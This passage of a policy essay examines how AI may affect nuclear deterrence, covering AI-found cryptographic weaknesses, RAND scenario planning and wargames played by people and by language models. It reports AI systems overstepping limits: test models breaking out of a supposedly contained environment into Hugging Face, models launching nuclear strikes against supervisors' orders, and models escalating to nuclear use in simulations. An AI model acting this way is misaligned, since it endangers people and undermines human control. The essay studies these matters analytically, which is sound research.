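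The nuclear-weapons researcher Thomas Fraise argued in The Conversation that Mythos reveals a gamble in nuclear deterrence. This seems right. A state that relies on deterrence is betting that its weapons will work when ordered and only then, for as long as it keeps them. It makes this bet without knowing all the flaws in its own systems or what tools its rivals will have in thirty years. The gamble is much older than Mythos, though, and an attacker who relied on malware would also be gambling, with its own cities at stake. The argument is a good reason to doubt that deterrence will last for ever, but it doesn't establish whether failure has become much more likely.

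### The cryptography findings

Command systems use cryptography to keep orders secret and to prove they are genuine. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, halved HAWK's effective key strength in 60 hours for about $100,000. Anthropic also reported a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use.

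On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers, on a theoretical attack against "post-quantum" standards, the codes meant to withstand future quantum computers. *Post-post-quantum encryption?* (DiMolfetta and Dille, 2026) reported that current systems were not at risk, but experts took Anthropic's papers as a reason to make codes easier to replace.

More serious findings stayed secret. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. NSA (2026) told the owners of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography at once. By law these systems include the ones that command military forces, so they presumably include nuclear command systems, although the announcement does not mention nuclear weapons. The NSA also warned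 that some equipment may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, particularly the parts that check whether a device's software is genuine. This is a bigger problem for armies than for websites, because military hardware often stays in service for decades.

The next day The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. Faisal also relays a report that OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography.

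*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise reported that the Trump administration had asked for a pause, and that it was unclear whether every company had complied. VandeHei wrote that the companies told the government they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could if they used enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

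Anthropic and OpenAI replied on 5 December in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They confirmed that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They did not mention a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. On 8 December the NSA pushed back against the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

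These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. An agency could ask two companies to pause one line of research and still believe it was not slowing AI. Two news organisations reported a request, so the government probably made one in some form. It remains unclear exactly what it asked for and what the companies did about it.

The severity of the weaknesses is also unclear. Faisal relays a Financial Times report in which two people said that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, a code that protects websites and online banking. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) write in *The world is not ending* that American security agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But a classified network may not use the same codes as a bank, so the security of RSA-2048 does not necessarily show whether nuclear command systems are secure.

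### Why the best evidence stays secret

Anthropic published the attacks that affected no system in use and withheld the ones that did. This was sensible, but it leaves the most practically important results out of the public record. The government is at least as secretive. The NSA has spent months running its own AI-driven tests of cryptographic standards and guards the results closely. VandeHei reports that it also examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows.

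Everyone involved would have even stronger reasons to hide a flaw in a nuclear command system. An attacker who revealed the flaw could no longer use it, because the rival would repair it. An owner who revealed it before repairing it would invite an attack, and one who revealed it afterwards would still show rivals how the system works. The public would probably hear nothing whether or not such systems had many flaws, so the absence of reports is only weak evidence that they are safe.

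Secrets of this size sometimes leak. The cryptography discussions began in the summer and were in the newspapers by December. But by then the government and the companies had decided to warn the public because millions of organisations had to replace their encryption, whereas repairing a nuclear command system would require no public warning.

### From commercial software to isolated networks

Tests on commercial software measure only part of what an attacker of a nuclear command system would have to do:

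| | Commercial software | Nuclear command system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to the program | Anyone can usually get a copy | The attacker has to steal or guess the design |
| Attempts | As many as the tester likes | Perhaps one |
| Feedback | The tester sees at once what worked | The attacker may learn only during the war |
| Success | One way in | Every link fails at a chosen moment |

Redundancy, the use of several links that can each carry an order, accounts for much of the difference in the last row. In an invented example, a government can reach its forces by six links. Skilled hackers have a 20 per cent chance of cutting any one of them at the right moment, and AI raises this to 80 per cent. The effect on the whole system depends on what the links have in common:

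| How the rival built its links | Chance of cutting all six without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six links with nothing in common | 0.006% | 26% |
| Five such links and a simple radio, which has a 5% chance of failing with or without AI | 0.002% | 1.6% |
| Six links that share a component, so that one flaw cuts them all | 20% | 80% |

In the first row, AI makes each link four times easier to cut and all the links together about 4,000 times easier, but the attack fails nearly three times in four. The simple radio in the second row limits the attacker's chance of success to 5 per cent, however good the AI becomes. The third row is the one that should worry a government, because two links that look separate may contain the same chip or commercial software, and the owner may not have noticed. Attackers would need to know which row described their rival, and they can't find out by trying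 an attack.

Success against commercial software carries over best to shared components of this kind, because an attacker can buy one and study it. It also carries over to the ordinary networks around a nuclear force, where an intruder might learn about maintenance or movements, or feed false information to a president's advisers, without breaking into a launch system.

The assumption that a network is isolated can also be wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's models, which were supposed to be taking a security test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) calls the break-in inadvertent. The designers of the test environment had thought it was contained, though they probably took less care than designers of a military network would.

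Mythos is good evidence that states will break into ordinary computers more often, including some that matter to nuclear forces. If an attacker stole a copy of a command system's software, a model like Mythos might well find flaws in it. Disabling a whole command system at a chosen minute would be much harder, and no public test of Mythos comes close to measuring that ability.

### Whether defenders gain as much

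Defenders can use the same models. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter in August 2026 warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The signatories added that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that intelligence officials from the Five Eyes, an alliance of English-speaking countries, gave a similar warning in June and urged leaders to use AI deliberately for defence.

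The owner of a nuclear command system should benefit from AI more than most defenders. It has the complete design, so it can build an exact copy and let an AI attack it thousands of times without alarming anyone. An attacker has to work from a partial copy and can't be sure that what works on it will work on the real system.

Repairing a flaw takes longer than finding one, however. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish changing the codes in their own systems in the first half of 2027, and they call that pace aggressive. A military that has to replace hardware in silos, aircraft and submarines will take longer. If both sides find the same flaw on the same day, an attacker that already has access to the network has an advantage until the defender finishes the repair.

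AI may not help defenders in every country equally. Russia's and China's armed forces presumably did not receive Mythos Preview. They would have to search their systems for vulnerabilities with their own models or with open ones, which trail the best American models by some months. For a US disarming strike, this gap matters more than whether AI generally favours defence.

Governments may also be giving attackers more targets. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems. A year later, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) described the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to do so in order to process information faster. The two may be describing different uses, since AI could advise commanders or transmit orders. Either use would add software to command systems, whose safety has depended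 partly on having little of it.

Defenders can protect their ability to retaliate more easily than they can prevent confusion. An attacker has to defeat every link to stop retaliation, but might need to corrupt only one system to cause a false alarm. If each of 150 systems had a 1 per cent chance of containing an intruder, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be 78 per cent. Most such intrusions would achieve nothing, but one in a warning system could persuade a government that an attack had begun, and even an intruder who only wanted to spy might look like the first stage of a disarming strike. A flaw in command systems, the subject of one wargame, can therefore threaten stability long before it is serious enough to weaken deterrence.

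Kimball proposes that nuclear states regularly report how they use AI in nuclear operations and allow independent audits. Audits could find shared components that the owners have missed. But an auditor who understood a command system well enough to certify it would also know where it was weak, so a state would probably trust only auditors from its own government.

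## RAND's scenarios of artificial general intelligence

Governments have to make nuclear plans now, although much of the evidence about AI and command systems is secret and the most worrying AI doesn't exist. Scenario analysis lets them plan without first settling what AI will be able to do. Planners describe several futures, ask how a plan would fare in each, and change the plan where it would fail.

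Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, made the method famous in the 1950s. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so Kahn wrote out invented ones step by step and borrowed the word "scenario" from the film industry. *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) contains a table of possible outcomes for the United States, ranging from 2 million deaths and economic recovery in a year to 160 million deaths and recovery in a century. Kahn wanted officials to see that these outcomes were very different and that preparation could affect which happened. One reviewer called the book "a moral tract on mass murder". The recovery times were also largely guesses, though the table made them look more certain.

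### Assumption-based planning

In 1993 James Dewar and three RAND colleagues published a guide to a more systematic method, assumption-based planning. It starts from an existing plan and has five steps:

1. List the assumptions on which the plan rests.
2. Pick out those that could fail during the period the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts, events that would show that an assumption was failing.
4. Take shaping actions, which help to keep the assumption true.
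5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Applied to Britain, which keeps one missile submarine on patrol, the method might produce a table like this:

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rival can find the submarine | Rival vessels keep turning up near it | Patrol a larger area | A second submarine at sea, or weapons on land |
| Orders can reach it | Investigators find intruders in the networks that carry orders | Replace weak codes | Written orders in the submarine's safe |
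| Enough of its warheads would get through | A rival starts launching thousands of interceptors | Negotiate limits on interceptors | More warheads or decoys |

In an audit like Stefanick's, analysts examine whether a particular sensor could find a submarine. In assumption-based planning, they consider what Britain would do if somebody found it by any method, so they can cover inventions that nobody has thought of. This also exposes weak hedges, such as a second submarine, since a sensor that could find one would probably find the other. Weapons on land would be a better hedge against such a sensor, though much more expensive for Britain.

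The signposts are less dependable, because a crew may never notice a skilful pursuer and a rival can improve its software without outsiders noticing. Planners therefore have to pay for some hedges before any warning appears, and the method doesn't include a way to work out how much to spend.

### Eight futures

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, drew on assumption-based planning but had no particular plan to test. They wrote short accounts of possible futures and listed the assumptions behind each. They first reviewed published work and drafted a set of scenarios, then discussed these with 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers, in interviews of about an hour. They asked which futures were most likely, which were preferable and what was missing, then revised the set into eight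 scenarios. They report the main themes of the interviews but not how many of the 26 held each view.

The scenarios differ in whether several actors develop AGI or one actor dominates, and in who gains power as a result. Many interviewees considered the first difference critical.

| Outcome | Several developers | One dominant developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
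| Its adversaries gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage (China) |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the variables are not independent. For example, if AGI became cheap to build, no single country could easily dominate it. Some of the stories also fit their categories loosely. In The Corked Bottle, a treaty supposedly halts AGI, but the United States and China both evade it and keep funding development.

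Three of the scenarios have very different implications for military power. In one, Cold War 2, the United States and China build roughly equal AGI, and the United States loses its clear military lead. Both countries deploy autonomous aircraft, ships and submarines, which makes accidental clashes more likely, and neither dares to slow down.

In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of its development. Rivals fall more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it. American military power grows, and the United States becomes as dominant as it was after the Cold War.

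In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears that the American lead will soon be permanent. It threatens to take Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made, and the crisis could escalate uncontrollably. Pavel and colleagues compare China's position to Japan's before Pearl Harbor, when Japanese leaders chose war over decline. They note that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and close trading ties with its rival, which might make it more cautious. As with MAIM, much would depend on whether China expected AI to neutralise its nuclear weapons soon.

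None of the eight scenarios specifies whether any country's nuclear forces could still retaliate. The omission matters most in The New '90s. In the real 1990s, Russia was poor and its army was weak, but it kept thousands of nuclear warheads, and the United States did not try to disarm it. An equally dominant America with AGI might have enormous wealth and influence and still be unable to dictate to Russia or China, so the scenario does not by itself imply the end of deterrence.

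### Wonder weapons

Jim Mitre, also of RAND, focuses on specific problems instead of whole futures. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) is his testimony to a Senate subcommittee about work done with Joel Predd. The first problem is that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that would give a decisive advantage to whoever had it first. The others are a gradual shift in the balance of power, amateurs who can make dangerous weapons, AI systems that act on their own, and instability caused by the race to build AGI.

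Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the victim unable to retaliate with a cyberattack. The name echoes the nuclear "splendid first strike", but the victim of a cyber strike could still launch any working missiles, so the weapon would threaten nuclear deterrence only if it also disabled nuclear command systems. Mitre's second problem is another reason for caution about wonder weapons, because the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first.

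Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if an AI company announced that its next model could do the work of a million excellent programmers. Officials can prepare an answer without knowing how likely the announcement is. Mitre recommends that they learn what current AI can do, experiment with it to find ways it might lead to a wonder weapon, and write plans for emergencies such as China unexpectedly taking the lead.

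The search for wonder weapons could make the fifth problem worse. Rivals may react to the search even if it finds nothing, much as Moscow reacted to SDI. The United States still has a good reason to search, because it can't defend against a method of attack it has never considered. It could alarm rivals less by focusing the search on weaknesses in its own forces.

### Riding out the transition

In nuclear strategy, a force that can "ride out" an attack can survive it and then retaliate, so its leaders don't have to launch on warning. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply the idea to AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They think an all-out race is dangerous because each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They would make the American AI industry harder to cripple and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons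 quickly, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

An unsigned review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), describes the proposals in more detail, including hardened and dispersed infrastructure, an intelligence centre to watch for dangerous uses of AI abroad, and an agency to develop countermeasures. The review also lists five assumptions behind the case for racing: the United States gets to AGI first, the benefits come quickly, rivals don't attack beforehand, the advantage lasts, and society copes with the disruption. Each assumption could be likely without all five being likely together, as with the five links in the claim that AI will end deterrence.

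Rideout depends on fewer things going right, because dispersed data centres would be useful whether the United States won, lost or tied the race, and would also help against ordinary sabotage. Jackson (2026) likewise makes resilience a core part of AI strategy in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*.

The review's main objection is that an AI able to improve itself might put a rival so far ahead that riding out the transition would only postpone defeat. Rideout works in many futures, but in the worst of them it relies on nuclear deterrence, so how serious the objection is depends largely on whether American submarines could still retaliate. If they could, even a rival with much better AI would take a terrible risk by attacking, and the United States could use the time to catch up. If the rival's AI could neutralise the submarines, resilient data centres would offer little protection.

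*Analytical Evaluation Report* also finds that Frelinger and Mueller contradict themselves by doubting that spies can tell when a rival is close to AGI while expecting them to spot dangerous uses of AI in time. Holding both views can be reasonable for hardware, since a hundred thousand interceptors are easier to see than a better algorithm, but it is much less reasonable for cyberweapons. The review adds that China might see American hardening as preparation for a conflict, which is plausible given that Soviet leaders saw a missile shield as preparation for a first strike.

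### Steps worth taking in any future

Planners often look for "no-regrets" actions, which are worth taking whatever happens. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) describes a January 2026 discussion of such actions between members of Congress and outside experts. The advice that Winter-Levy and Lalwani drew from their audit is largely of this kind. Bringing AI experts into nuclear planning takes few resources and also protects against exaggerated claims about AI. Finding and repairing flaws in nuclear systems that an advanced AI could exploit is worthwhile even if AI stalls, because human hackers could exploit many of the same flaws. However, a list of those flaws would be valuable to spies. Regular contact with rivals makes it easier to explain an accident or a false alarm, whatever caused it, and avoiding talk of a race for a wonder weapon has no downside.

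A "dead hand" fails the same test because it would help only in a future where an AI could cut a government off from its weapons.

More expensive measures are harder to judge. One approach is to compare options by their regret, meaning how much worse an option turns out than the best choice for that future. In this invented example the numbers are total losses, including the cost of preparing:

| | AI never threatens the arsenal | AI threatens it gradually | AI threatens it suddenly | Largest regret |
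| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 50 | 100 | 60 |
| Prepare modestly | 5 | 10 | 80 | 40 |
| Launch a crash programme | 30 | 32 | 40 | 30 |

A planner who wants to minimise the largest regret should choose the crash programme. If the planner leaves out the sudden threat, modest preparation is much the better choice, with a largest regret of only 5. On average, the crash programme does better than modest preparation only if the sudden threat is at least 35 per cent likely. Planners who use regret don't have to estimate probabilities, but whoever chooses the futures has a lot of influence over the result. Pavel and colleagues chose their eight futures for impact, not likelihood, so a government that prepared fully for all of them would probably spend too much.

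### Why detailed stories persuade

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet relations that year. The two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the average estimate was 0.47 per cent for the combination and 0.14 per cent for the suspension. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

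The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that experts who worked through detailed scenarios raised their estimates for so many of them that the probabilities added up to more than 100 per cent.

The New '90s scenario is easy to imagine, but it requires at least seven things to happen: AI favours attackers, the US government takes control of it, the United States can manage without foreign suppliers, rivals stay more than a year behind, the AGI does what its makers want, society copes with the disruption, and adversaries are too weak to object. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all seven would be 21 per cent. That figure applies only to this scenario, and the United States might become dominant in other ways.

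Defenders of scenarios worry about the opposite mistake. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable" and so never consider what later surprises them. A detailed story helps prevent this by making a strange possibility feel familiar, but that familiarity can also make it seem too likely. Readers can benefit from the story if they don't take its vividness as evidence that the events are likely.

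### What scenarios leave out

Scenarios also reflect their authors' assumptions. Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and would transform the world, so AI doesn't level off for technical reasons in any of their eight futures. They warn that they interviewed mainly AI experts, whose blind spots may have shaped the scenarios. CFG, a European think tank, arranged five scenarios by the speed of AI progress as well as its concentration, and in one of them progress plateaus. The choice of variables therefore partly determines which dangers readers will think about. A study built around whether nuclear forces survive would have produced different scenarios.

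Pavel and colleagues don't predict any of their eight futures, so they won't have made a wrong forecast if none of them happens. Others make predictions that can turn out wrong. AI Futures Project presents *AI 2040* as both a forecast and a recommendation, and had earlier predicted that the race to superintelligence would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. CFG's plateau scenario includes dated details, such as models that still fumble basic reasoning in 2026. That detail has already proved wrong, since AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October of that year.

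Scenarios are usually defended as a way to test plans. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, accept that nobody knows when AGI will come or what it will do, but argue that a government which assumed it away would have no ideas ready if it arrived. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) likewise examines the rivalry between the United States and China without judging whether or when AGI will emerge. This is a good defence, because a fire drill can be useful even if the building never burns down. But a scenario used this way should reveal a weakness in an actual plan, and Pavel and colleagues leave it to their readers to find one.

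Readers can at least check the assumptions as events unfold. The New '90s requires rivals to be more than a year behind, but Pimpale estimated that China was about seven months behind in mid-2026. The scenario also assumes that AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, which looks more accurate so far. These checks can't predict what officials would do in a crisis, which is partly why RAND also runs scenarios with live players, as *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes.

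## Wargames with invented capabilities, played by people and by language models

A wargame puts players in an invented crisis and has them decide what to do under set rules. Its designers can give the players a weapon that nobody has, tell them how well it works and watch what they do with it. The game can show how people behave when they believe that they or their rivals have such a weapon, but not whether the weapon is possible, because the designers have assumed that it is. Such beliefs matter because, as RAND's 2017 workshops concluded, a capability may be destabilising even if it only looks real.

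### A secret way to block a nuclear launch

For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran the same game with 580 players in 115 teams over about two years. Some played online, and others played at universities, at military colleges, at Sandia (an American nuclear weapons laboratory), and in Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 71 per cent of players were American, and 56 per cent had at least 15 years of professional experience. Roughly one in six had expertise in nuclear weapons, and a similar share had expertise in cybersecurity. The online players ranged from students to a former head of state.

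Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State". In the first crisis, its neighbour, an equally strong nuclear power called "Other State", stirs up a revolt in a border region and takes over the region. In the second, Other State invades and considers being the first to use nuclear weapons. Each team wrote a plan for each crisis, choosing from 16 kinds of action, and the players answered surveys about their reasons. Jacquelyn Schneider told The Record that games like this are closer to a meeting of the National Security Council than to moving miniature tanks around a map.

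The organisers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. The first group had an exploit, a secret way into Other State's nuclear command system. These teams were told that it had a high probability of success and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. The second group had a flaw in its own command system and was told, in almost the same words, that Other State had an exploit against it. The third group had both the exploit and the flaw, and the fourth had neither.

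Schneider and colleagues made the exploit stronger than any they thought likely. They thought a real one could work this well only against a highly centralised command system with very few backups. If even this exploit had not changed the players' behaviour, weaker ones would have had little effect.

| What the teams did | Exploit and flaw | Exploit only | Flaw only | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
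| First crisis: put nuclear forces on alert | 38% | 41% | 28% | 28% |
| Second crisis: used the exploit | 92% | 82% | had none | had none |
| Second crisis: used nuclear weapons | 11% | 21% | 0% | 0% |

In the first crisis, about 60 per cent of players whose team had only a flaw said it had made them more cautious about using nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work at all. Many scholars had expected the flaw to be the greater danger, because a state that fears losing control of its weapons might fire them early, but that didn't happen.

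The exploit made teams bolder. Roughly ten teams used nuclear weapons in the second crisis, and all of them had an exploit. If exploits made no difference, the chance of that would be about one in a thousand. The figures on nuclear alerts are less convincing. By a rough calculation, a gap as large as the one in the first crisis would occur by chance about one time in five.

Exploits also encouraged conventional attacks on Other State's nuclear forces. In the second crisis, 43 teams described plans to stop Other State from launching its nuclear weapons. Twenty relied on hacking alone, 19 combined it with other attacks such as air strikes, and only four left it out. Many players thought hacking was less likely to escalate the crisis because it was harder to see and trace. That could be a serious misjudgement if Other State took the intrusion for the start of a disarming strike.

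Having a flaw of their own discouraged teams from hacking only while the crisis was mild. In the first crisis, 45 per cent of the teams with only an exploit used it, compared with about half that share of the teams that also had a flaw. In the second crisis, the difference disappeared. A mutual threat to hack command systems may therefore fail as a deterrent in a more serious crisis, when deterrence matters most.

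These results are mixed news for nuclear deterrence. Nearly four in five of the teams with only an exploit kept their nuclear weapons out of the second crisis, although their briefing implied that Other State probably couldn't retaliate. One player reported being "overruled and impeached" for pushing to use the arsenal. But most of the same teams were willing to attack the command system of an equally armed rival, which might have launched its weapons in response if the exploit had failed.

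Teams with a flaw sometimes took dangerous steps to protect their ability to retaliate. Some gave launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or to automatic systems, as Goldstein and Salib expect a threatened state to do. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under that plan, a hacker who accidentally disrupted the command system could start a nuclear war. Another team planned to announce that every nuclear site could strike back on its own authority if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

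Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in an exploit is more dangerous than fear of a flaw. They advise governments to build command systems with fewer central hubs and more separate links, so that no attacker can be sure of disabling them. Governments might also refrain from hacking each other's command systems, but they would have no real way to check that rivals were doing the same.

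The evidence for overconfidence is mixed. The organisers had told teams that the exploit would probably work, so relying on it was reasonable. Nobody played Other State or decided whether the exploit had worked, so no team could discover that it had been too confident. Better evidence comes from the teams without an exploit, just over 30 per cent of whom still wrote one into their plans for the second crisis. Many teams with a flaw also planned to fix it or show that they could cope with it, although their briefing gave them no way to do so.

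The finding about fear is also limited, because each team made one plan per crisis and never saw Other State use its exploit. So the game is better evidence of how leaders might react when they learn of a flaw than of what they would do as their links to the weapons failed one by one.

A later article in the *Texas National Security Review*, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that the structure of a network determines whether hacking it is feasible. The game's designers had decided in advance that hacking was feasible, by assuming an exploit that worked against the whole system.

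### The "Day After AGI" exercises

Players in RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises must judge for themselves whether a claimed capability is real. Ten to 16 people spend two hours advising the president on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They usually play members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who meet on national security, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser.

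Predd and colleagues report on six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that China has decided to spend $200 billion on building AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

RAND recruits current and former officials, and analysts from its own staff and elsewhere. *Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) lists 50 players over four runs of another scenario in the series. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts. RAND's later exercises on AI-designed viruses involved 119 people in ten runs.

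In "Two Moonshots", players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players' views of this advantage also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Players more worried about AI's danger to humanity were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

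The players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether an advantage in AGI would last. Tan's model of the AGI race assumes that it would, since the winner dominates the loser completely. The exercise suggests that officials who share this assumption would take greater risks, whether or not it is true.

However, the exercise doesn't show that the belief caused the aggression. A player who already distrusted China might have found both the advantage and the aggressive response more convincing. RAND could test this by telling a randomly chosen half of the groups that experts expect the advantage to last, and the other half that experts expect China to catch up within a year. The hacking game is stronger on this point because it assigned exploits to teams at random.

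In "Robot Insurgency", a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and at first nobody knows who is responsible. If China was responsible, players regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for instance against Taiwan. If an AI system had acted on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to stop it spreading. They saw the two responses as incompatible. In the second turn, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. A government that guessed wrong before then could move towards war with another nuclear power, even if AI had not put either side's weapons at risk.

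### Nuclear crises played by language models

Language models can play far more games than people can, and at much lower cost. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries and found that most escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted with changes to the scenario. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 later models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Companies have since replaced all these models.

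In the best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), strategy professor Kenneth Payne had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. Each model led one of two invented superpowers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, both models assessed the crisis, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

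At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. Each model played 14 times, counting the game against itself twice:

| | Used nuclear weapons | Threatened an all-out nuclear attack, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | twice, both by accident |

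No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side backed down only a quarter of the time. The 95% in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) is the share of games in which both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. It is a different measure from the other 95% figure, and the match is a coincidence.

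GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its opponents were slow to expect this. In one game, Gemini predicted on the final turn that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces, citing its record of threatening more than it carried out, and lost to a nuclear attack. GPT-5.2's past restraint was a poor guide to its behaviour once the stakes changed, which is also a reason for caution about predicting what leaders will do from how they acted in past crises.

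### Rules that reward escalation

The high rate of nuclear use depends partly on Payne's game design. The side that escalated more on a given turn generally gained "territory", and a large enough lead ended the game immediately. Under the rules, mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. If only one model chose it, that model could therefore win before its rival could reply. In effect the rules allowed a disarming strike, although the study was not about one. The models didn't see the scores attached to each action, but they saw the territory change after every turn and could learn that escalation tended to gain it.

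Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation. In one of the seven scenarios, both models were told that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate", which is close to what analysts fear AI might make true. Two of the three cases of all-out nuclear war occurred in this scenario. But in another game with the same instructions, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, and it chose to de-escalate.

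Payne also included random accidents. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that took the action knew the change was accidental. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on LessWrong, objects that accidents never made an action milder. There were 46 accidents in the 21 games, and the totals include the resulting actions. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe action it had chosen.

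Longer games also give players more chances to use nuclear weapons. An average game had about 31 moves, counting both sides, so if each move had a 10 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 96 per cent of games would contain at least one. According to the LessWrong post, the most aggressive model chose nuclear strikes in at most 11 per cent of its actions. In the hacking game, 9 per cent of the human teams used nuclear weapons in the second crisis, where each team made a single plan. The two games are too different for a proper comparison, but the models may not have been much more aggressive per decision than people.

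Language models may also be acting out a story. The briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and dramatic, and models in that role wrote about using their unpredictability as a tool. Payne answers that each model played both countries and kept its own style in each. That is a good reason to think the differences between the models are real, but it is weaker evidence about what they had in common, such as their readiness to use nuclear weapons.

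Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that readiness comes from the texts models are trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are full of threats and resolve, and much less has been written on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on rivals believing them. A model trained on these texts would learn how strategists write and how governments threaten, but little about what leaders say in private.

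Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide evidence about models, not about people. They would use models to write scenarios, help human players think through an enemy's likely moves and search the notes afterwards for patterns. Their conclusion seems right for anyone who wants to know what a president would do. The models' behaviour is still worth studying, because officials may ask models for advice. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but people already use such models to inform strategists.

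### Newer models, asked one question at a time

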